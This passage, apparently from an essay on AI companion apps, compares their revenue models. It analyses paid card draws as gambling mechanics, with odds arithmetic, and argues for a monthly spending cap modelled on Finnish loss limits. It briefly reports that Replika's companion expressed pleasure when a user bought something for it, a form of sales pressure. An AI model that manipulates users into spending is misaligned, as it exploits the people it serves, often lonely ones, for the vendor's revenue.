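| A companion sold mainly by subscription, such as Nomi | Steady affection | Little directly, but fewer cancellations | Weak |
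| A general assistant, such as ChatGPT | Useful answers, advice and sometimes comfort | Some advertising, or a loss on the heaviest subscribers | Poor |

Rauh and colleagues call Linky's card draws explicit gambling mechanisms, and the arithmetic of a stake does apply to them. Suppose a draw costs $1 and has a 1% chance of producing the card a user wants. Getting the card costs $100 on average, but about 37% of users still don't have it after 100 draws, and one in 20 has to spend about $300 or more. A rule that halved the price of a draw would halve the cost of the same number of draws, just as halving the stake does for bets.

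In money terms, such a draw is far worse than roulette. A roulette player loses an average of 5.4p on a £2 spin. Cards have no cash value, so someone who spends £2 on them loses the full £2, as much as the average loss on 37 spins. The buyer does get a picture they may enjoy.

Gifts and levels need a different limit. A maximum price per purchase would not limit spending on Maoxiang's top-ups, which are already tiny. The Finnish loss limit is the better model. In an app, it would cap total spending per day or month, stated in real money. In-app currencies make spending hard to follow, as Rauh and colleagues point out, and leftover amounts give users a reason to come back and buy more. Rauh and colleagues also found that Replika's companion expressed pleasure when a user bought something for it, which is a kind of sales pressure that a roulette terminal can't apply.

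A spending cap would be easy for a regulator to check and would not restrict unpaid conversation. Current American rules against points and rewards mostly protect minors, so an adult can still spend without limit on a character's affection. Even with a spending cap, someone who pays a flat $20 a month could talk to a companion all night.
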